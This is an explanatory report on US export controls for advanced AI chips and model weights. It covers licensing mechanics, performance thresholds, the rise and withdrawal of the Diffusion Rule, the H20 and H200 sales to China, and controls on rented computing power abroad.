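# Export controls on AI chips and model weights: which governments have them and what they leave uncovered

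## What is an export control, and why apply one to AI?

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending an item abroad or releasing it to a foreign person. Governments control weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since the Cold War, many governments have agreed on their control lists through bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states decide by consensus. In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, began to require licences for the chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips from China. In January 2025 it wrote a similar rule for certain model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. It never enforced that rule and withdrew it in November 2026.

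The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department licenses weapons exports separately, and the Treasury administers financial sanctions.

### From list entry to licence decision

An exporter first has to establish whether the EAR apply. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods with a link to US technology. An item that is "subject to the EAR" needs a licence only if another provision of the regulations requires one.

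The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the list has ten categories, each with the same five groups, and every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry on the list is labeled EAR99.

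Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The exporter looks these up on the Country Chart, a table with countries down the side and reasons along the top. An X in the cell means that the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies. In a hypothetical example from BIS, an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The national-security column has an X for Chad, and the item is too valuable for the low-value exception, which the entry caps at $5,000. Unless a second exception applies, the exporter must apply for a licence. Some entries, including those for AI chips, refer the exporter to a separate provision instead of the chart. Even if the cell is blank, the exporter must still check who the customer is and what the customer will do with the item. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a specific company without publishing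 a new rule, by sending it what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter.

The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no default answer. In October 2023, BIS (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for Macau or for Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China. It generally set a presumption of approval for the other destinations that needed a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller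 ships to customers in the United States. The licence requirement itself did not change. The same requirement can work as a near-ban or as managed trade, so knowing that a country has one reveals little about how many chips it lets through.

BIS defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, which includes sending a file. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a chip company that shows controlled design technology to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in its California office has made a deemed export to China. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country, even if the item does not move.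 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that BIS now counts a data centre's switch from a permitted to a prohibited use of its chips as a transfer that needs authorisation.

### Controls on items, users, uses and services

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sorts the US measures into four kinds in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*. One kind, list-based controls, applies to the item itself. The obvious AI example is entry 3A090, which covers advanced chips based on their performance, whoever the buyer is.

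End-user controls restrict exports to particular recipients. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to send them items subject to the EAR. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, is on the list.

End-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with an item, so they can restrict items that could otherwise be exported freely. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the newest one, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The same chips may go to a neighbouring data centre without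 a licence if no other control applies there.

Service controls restrict people's work, even when no controlled item changes hands. In October 2022 BIS told all "US persons", which includes both individuals and firms, that they needed a licence for any activity supporting advanced chip production in China. An American engineer would need one even to maintain wholly foreign machines in a Chinese factory that makes such chips. BIS based the measure on an older power over support for weapons of mass destruction, judging that helping to make advanced chips could amount to such support. CSIS calls that judgement novel.

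### A chip designed in California and made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States, so a control that applied only to goods leaving the country would not cover them. For example, a company might design a data-centre chip in California, have it made in Taiwan, and sell it through a distributor to a buyer in Malaysia.

A foreign-made product generally falls under the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. The Taiwanese chip may contain no American parts, but the foreign direct product rule can still cover it because of how it was made. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reproduces the definition of a "direct product" as the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software.

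The advanced computing version of the rule has three conditions. First, the chip must match one of the specified entries, such as 3A090. Second, it must have one of two links to American technology. One link is that the chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, as it would be if the California design or US chip-design software were listed. The other is that it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself the direct product of listed US technology. Third, the chip's destination must fall within the rule, and in the text in force in April 2026 every destination in the world did.

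If the Taiwanese chip meets all three conditions, the distributor's sale to Malaysia is a reexport under US law, although neither the factory nor the buyer is American. Since November 2026, Malaysia has been on a list of countries to which such sales generally need a licence, with an exception for certain US-related buyers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Even in a country without this requirement, the distributor would need a licence to sell to a local subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS restated this in May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports. If the Malaysian buyer later handed the chip to another firm in Malaysia, that would be an in-country transfer.

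Under the rule, the US government claims authority over goods in foreign factories that it does not own, because chip factories depend on American tools and design software. That dependence is currently widespread. CSIS concludes that, under the wording BIS adopted in December 2024 for chipmaking equipment, practically every chip counts as US-origin. A factory that operated without American technology would fall outside the rule, unless some other link brought it under the rule's scope.

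### How the rules measure a chip

A list entry needs a number that separates the chips under control from the rest. For AI chips the main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score whichever format the manufacturer quotes. The formal text counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and doubles the count because each step contains two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds normally already include that doubling.

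Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that the company introduced in 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its fastest version. This is the "dense" figure, which leaves out a shortcut for skipping zeros that roughly doubles the advertised speed. The calculation is then

989 × 16 = 15,824

BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023, partly to simplify the arithmetic. Under that version, a TPP of 4,800 is enough to bring a chip under control, which equals 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H100 scores about 3.3 times that threshold. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 data-centre rule with about 750 H100s, which gives nearly the same value, 16,000 TPP each.

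TPP measures the theoretical peak performance of a single chip, so it does not account for the computing power a buyer can get by connecting many weaker chips. A fixed threshold also lets designers aim just below it.

### Chips and weights as things to control

Developers of AI need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, and only computing power comes as physical goods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of research on governing AI through hardware, gives three properties that distinguish computing power from data, algorithms and trained models. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can supply one customer and refuse another. It is quantifiable, and the number of operations is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

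The case for controlling chips is stronger because training a leading model takes so many of them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. One H100 chip running constantly at its theoretical peak would need about 320 years to perform that many. Ten thousand would need twelve days, and somewhat longer in practice, since no cluster runs at its peak all the time. A smuggler with one suitcase of chips therefore could not train a leading model, although many such shipments together might supply enough. There are also few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that factories need for the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could in principle control the whole supply.

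These properties make chips easier to control than the alternatives, but not necessarily easy to control. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Ansari also points out that chip controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide: checking what a buyer does after the sale, noticing when goods travel on through a third country, and stopping a restricted company from renting the same computing power. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. The concentration of manufacturing that makes control possible may also not last.

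Model weights are a file, so they have almost none of the chip's advantages for export control. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent abroad over an ordinary internet connection. Unlike selling a chip, copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Customs officers have nothing to count, and a government cannot recall a copy once it is out.

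BIS placed its entry for model weights, 4E091, in the group for technology rather than goods. Sending technology abroad counts as an export, but BIS does not count sending a file under strong end-to-end encryption as one if, among other conditions, the sender does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. The rule depends more on who can read the file than on where it is. The EAR also exclude technology and software that their owner has published without restrictions on further distribution, including by posting them on the internet. Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, fit that description.

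There is still an argument for controlling weights. They contain the result of the whole training run, so anyone who obtains them avoids nearly all of its cost and needs only enough chips to run the model. A few developers hold the most capable unpublished weights, and secrecy limits access to these much as scarcity limits access to chips. But that secrecy depends on the developers' computer security. A licence requirement does little to prevent theft, although it can oblige an honest company to ask permission before sending its weights abroad.

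### What governments want from the controls

The official reasons are mostly military. BIS stated in 2023 that advanced chips and supercomputers matter for weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these. It also stated that China wants the models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Human rights were also a reason from the start. The October 2022 press release, quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, listed China's ability to "commit human rights abuses" among the things the controls would restrict. European Union law allows member states to add national controls on grounds of public security and human rights. China's 2020 export control law refers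 more loosely to national security and national interests.

Senior US officials have also described a broader aim of staying ahead. Shortly before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead and now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production Of Advanced*. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

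The military aim and the technological one overlap, but they call for different controls. A government that only wants to deny computing power to a foreign army could still allow sales to civilian companies it trusts not to pass the chips on. If it wants a lead over another country's entire industry, it has to restrict ordinary commercial sales as well. The US chip rules fit the second aim better, because they cover commercial products that are many steps removed from any weapon. Officials would answer that civilian and military users in China can't be told apart reliably enough to base a rule on the difference.

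Some researchers also see export controls as a way to make AI development safer wherever it takes place. Ansari surveys proposals for an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, a treaty on secure chips, and a "pause button" that would cap the computing power available for training. Belfield, one of the researchers in that survey, regards the US controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime for the best AI chips. Existing law is poorly suited to this purpose because an export control applies only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. It does not limit what an American company trains on American chips at home, however dangerous the model might be. A safety regime would have to bind the exporting country too, and other states would want to verify its compliance. Ansari considers the hardware for such checks the least mature part of the field.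 Meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough to be useful.

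## Which AI chips does the United States control, and where may they go?

The US controls cover data-centre chips above a set level of performance, which includes almost every chip that companies use to train leading AI models. As of December 2026, a seller needs a licence to send these chips to about 45 countries, or to send them anywhere if the customer is headquartered in China. Most of Europe, Japan and other close partners can buy them without a licence. Chinese buyers can apply for chips at roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a 2024 product, but should expect a refusal for anything much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached this position over four years. It tightened the rules several times, wrote a worldwide quota system that it never enforced, and twice reopened sales to China that it had blocked.

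### From connection speed to density

BIS imposed the first restrictions in August 2022 through is-informed letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD, which then needed a licence to sell their best data-centre chips to China. The rule of October 2022 extended the requirement to all sellers. A chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds: a processing score of 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP, and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with the chips around it. It matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly have to share their results.

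Nvidia's A100, its leading chip before the H100, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did the same calculations but exchanged data at 400. It later modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both modified chips to China without a licence.

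BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping connection speed from the test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the replacement, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its connections were, so the A800 and H800 came under control. The strictest part of the entry also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to combine. BIS also created a lower band for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For some chips in this band, a seller could notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence.

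Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres, which gives

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 therefore missed the first test of the lower band by 32 points of TPP and the second by about 0.3 of density.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also extended the licence requirement to many more places. The requirement originally applied to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. From 17 November 2023 it applied to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, 43 countries by Mondaq's count. D:1 lists countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4 lists those that raise concerns about missile technology. Countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, two groups of US partners, were exempt.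 BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries, so the requirement also applied to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operated.

### Memory and contract manufacturers

AI chips are idle much of the time while they wait for data, so their useful speed depends on memory as well as arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In December 2024 BIS gave HBM its own entry, 3A090.c. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the wider package as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its domestic chip industry. The memory control affects Chinese chip designers directly, because a processor made in a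 Chinese factory is of limited use for AI without fast memory.

The HBM requirement applies only to Macau and the D:5 countries. According to eCFR's *Regional stability*, a section of the online edition of US federal regulations, BIS presumes approval of licence applications for recipients there whose headquarters and ultimate parent are elsewhere, and presumes denial for the rest. A Korean-owned factory in China thus has a much better chance of a licence than a Chinese-owned one.

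Another weakness of the chip controls was that a manufacturer may not know what it is making. A foundry produces chips to other companies' designs, and a separate firm often packages and tests them. A Chinese company that can't order chips itself can use an intermediary. In 2024 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a chip it had made for that customer turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

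The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip it makes with an advanced process, broadly 16 nanometres or below, is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption if the chip's designer is "approved" by BIS or qualifies as "authorized", an interim status for designers from allied places. It can also do so if it, or a packaging company on a BIS list, attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This threshold separates most phone and car chips from large AI processors such as the H100, which has 80 billion.

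In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers about eight more months, until 31 December 2026, to apply for approved status. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule tightened controls by removing two ways of overcoming the presumption for designers with a location or parent company in D:1, D:4, D:5 or five newly controlled countries. It also requires a licence for any chip in the strictest category, wherever the chip is going, if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized because Israel is outside the eligible country groups. Those without approved status therefore face immediate disruption, although Israel is a close US partner and the rule's main target is China.

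### A quota for most of the world

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the licence requirement for the most capable chips from about 40 countries to every country, and sorted countries into three tiers.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. BIS would presume approval for exports to these partners. Macau and the D:5 countries formed the bottom tier, with a presumption of denial. Everyone else, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Brazil, was in the middle and received a quota. BIS would presume approval until a country had received chips worth 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further applications. With an H100 at 15,824 TPP, that is

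790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

A middle-tier country could get up to twice as much if its government gave the United States security assurances, but that would still have been only about 100,000 H100s for the whole country. By 2026, US laboratories were running single systems of more than 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

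Companies could get around the quotas through advance authorisation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS would offer data-centre operators two kinds. A "universal" authorisation would let a company from the United States or certain partner countries build data centres without further licences anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. A "national" authorisation would let a company based outside the arms-embargoed countries build them without further licences in specified locations.

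A worldwide quota made sense if chips could reach China from anywhere, because a rule that covers a fixed list of countries encourages smugglers to go through a country that is not on the list. Nvidia and several allied governments objected to the quota. The United States also wanted other countries to build their AI systems on American technology before China could offer an alternative, and the quota gave middle-tier countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

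On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) reports that the agency enforced the earlier country-based requirements instead. The worldwide requirement and the quotas were still in the printed regulations in June 2026, so exporters could not learn the policy in force from the text. Crowell & Moring describe the guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese-headquartered companies as resolving an ambiguity that this rollback had created.

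### The H20 ban and its reversal

Before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the government had told it by letter that exporting the chip to China now required a licence. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. TPP measures neither, and the H20's memory is faster than the original H100's. Generating text requires constant reading from memory, so the H20 is better at running finished models than you would expect from its low TPP. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

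The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it licences would be granted. In August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the licensed sales. This arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging fees for licence applications.

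The Chinese government then discouraged purchases, so US permission was no longer enough for a sale to go ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, that state media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and that officials barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

### Case-by-case review for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100 and has faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824 is nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the 2023 threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision in the rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported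 to China* (2026) named AMD's MI325X alongside the H200.

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, only if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, is narrowly within both limits. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, has a TPP of about 36,000 and exceeds both. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This prevents a company from designing a new chip to fall just under the limits, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and the H20.

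An exporter has to certify several further things before BIS will apply the more favourable review:

- Exports of the product to China and Macau will stay within the 50 per cent cap. BIS measures it in TPP, against everything US customers have received for use in the United States since the product went on sale. A seller that had shipped a million H200s at home could therefore send up to 500,000 to China.
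- The exports will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that such orders need.
- The chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer will screen its customers so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, although it may test a sample rather than every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale.

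The exporter must also name intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

These conditions depend heavily on what companies certify. A US laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, but it cannot observe who later uses the chip in a Chinese data centre. BIS may check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it can check sales figures in the United States more easily than customer lists in China.

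A 25 per cent tariff accompanies the policy but does not appear in the BIS rule. The favourable review covers only exports from the United States, so a shipment straight from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200, still faces a presumption of denial. The chip therefore has to enter the United States for testing, and the government collects the tariff when it arrives, as a charge on an import rather than an export. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) explains that this detour lets the government take its share legally.

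Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, defended the change by saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have reached a similar conclusion. They hoped that H200 sales would slow China's effort to build its own chips, while the ban on Blackwell preserved an American lead. The plan works only if Chinese companies buy enough H200s to neglect domestic suppliers, but not enough to catch up with American laboratories. The 50 per cent cap reduces only the risk that they buy too many.

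### The law since 19 November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its country tiers, data-centre authorisations and entry for model weights. It restored the basic licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6. BIS kept two parts of the old framework, a licence exception for certain chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. Because of that scope, a foreign-made server containing a controlled chip remains under US jurisdiction.

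Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that the new list has about 45 countries, up from about 40 on the earlier one. The additions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to pose a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* describes an earlier draft, from 2025, that paired controls on Malaysia and Thailand with the end of the Diffusion Rule. Huang had said in general remarks that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

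BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case, considering US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and whether its authorities cooperate with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors give these governments a reason to police chips themselves. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

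Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need this licence in the five countries if the exporter files monthly reports. Each report must list the parties and their parents, the chips' final destination, their model and TPP, and the quantity. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for a licence. BIS presumably finds American companies easier to inspect and punish. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local competitors.

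In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from D:4 to A:5 in recognition of its military partnership with the United States. This would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of approved recipients. The list covers Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned corporations, and eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI) and their subsidiaries. It also includes the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, but only for 270 days. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) gives 6 April 2027 as the date their approval expires unless BIS acts. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval again. Other recipients in the UAE need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant.

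The table lists the main requirements for advanced AI chips. For China, it combines the January 2026 text with the summary in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Destination or recipient | Licence requirement | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, chips below both January 2026 limits | Yes | Case by case for exports from the United States that meet the conditions |
| China and Macau, all other chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |
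| Other D:5 countries, such as Russia and Iran | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau, in any country | Yes | Presumption of denial in the January text; possibly case by case for lower-performance chips since November |
| D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, A:5 and A:6 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for recipients with a US headquarters or parent | Case by case |
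| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except where the consignee and all end users are approved | Presumption of approval |
| All other destinations | None based on destination alone | Not applicable |

The policy for Chinese companies abroad is uncertain. The January rule allowed case-by-case review only for end users located in China or Macau, so a Chinese company could seek H200s for Shanghai on better terms than for its subsidiary in Jakarta. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the November rule extends case-by-case review of lower-performance chips to companies headquartered in China, and the summary does not limit this to companies located there. If that reading is correct, BIS has removed this difference by relaxing the policy for subsidiaries.

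Chips going to recipients in the bottom row can still need a licence under the end-user and end-use controls, including the November control on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

### How many H200s have gone to China?

Very few H200s had reached mainland China by the summer of 2026, although both governments had agreed to large numbers. China accepted several hundred thousand in January, according to Reuters reporting cited by Engadget. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips. Nvidia had not delivered any, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been minimal.

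The first sizeable deliveries followed within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two companies had each received roughly 10,000 chips. Together, that is about 5 per cent of the 400,000 or more that they and Alibaba had approval to buy in January; the article's figure of 2.5 per cent covers only one of the deliveries. China's National Development and Reform Commission approves each purchase separately and wanted most of the chips to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the data-centre capacity to run them. Nvidia's reported stock of 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts, more than all of Hong Kong's existing data centres provide.

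In November Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast, but did not explain why.

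Nvidia has not disclosed how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200. If all of it did, the company sold between 80,000 and 96,000 of the chips that quarter, assuming a price of $25,000 to $30,000 each. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion at the same prices, so most of them cannot have been part of those sales. They may include stock that Nvidia or its distributors still own. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as exported even if no Chinese company can use it. Based on the available reports, tens of thousands are probably in use on the mainland, while more than ten times as many could count as exported under US rules.

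China's government limited licensed sales in 2026 more than BIS did. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The low sales are therefore weak evidence that the American conditions are strict. If Beijing changed its policy, buyers could quickly receive the stock in Hong Kong.

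### Proposals in Congress

BIS made the H200 decision under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to change its licensing policy without notice or public comment, so a later administration could reverse the decision just as quickly. Two bills would write limits into statute.

The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December, around the time of Trump's H200 announcement. The January rule includes a weaker requirement that exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. The Act would make priority for US buyers a statutory duty, which BIS could not drop by revising its own rule.

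The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in individual licences, similar to the one it has in major arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before allowing the sale of advanced chips to China or another adversary, and lawmakers would have 30 days to block the sale. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill after the H200 announcement. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, which sent it to the full House.

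## Do the controls reach computing power that is rented?

They reach some of it. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. The new rule still lets Chinese companies rent smaller amounts abroad, and it does not cover data centres in the United States. Lawyers have questioned whether BIS had the legal authority for the whole rule.

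### How renting got around the chip controls

A customer who rents computing power uses chips in a data centre over the internet and never receives them. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

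The opinions had little effect on China's access to computing power at the time, because the controls on AI chips were still years away. They became important once BIS began to restrict sales. The October 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, because it covered exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly treat chips as being "for" a Chinese company if, for example, a Malaysian data centre bought them and rented them to that company.

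Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of the growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These figures don't show how many chips Chinese companies rented, and neither do import statistics, because smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China.

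BIS addressed renting in May 2025 but left ordinary commercial renting possible. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement on suppliers of chips to rental companies that train AI models for Chinese customers. BIS told these suppliers to treat such training as a red flag that someone might use the chips for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training a model that might support those uses.

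### Who needs a licence under section 744.24

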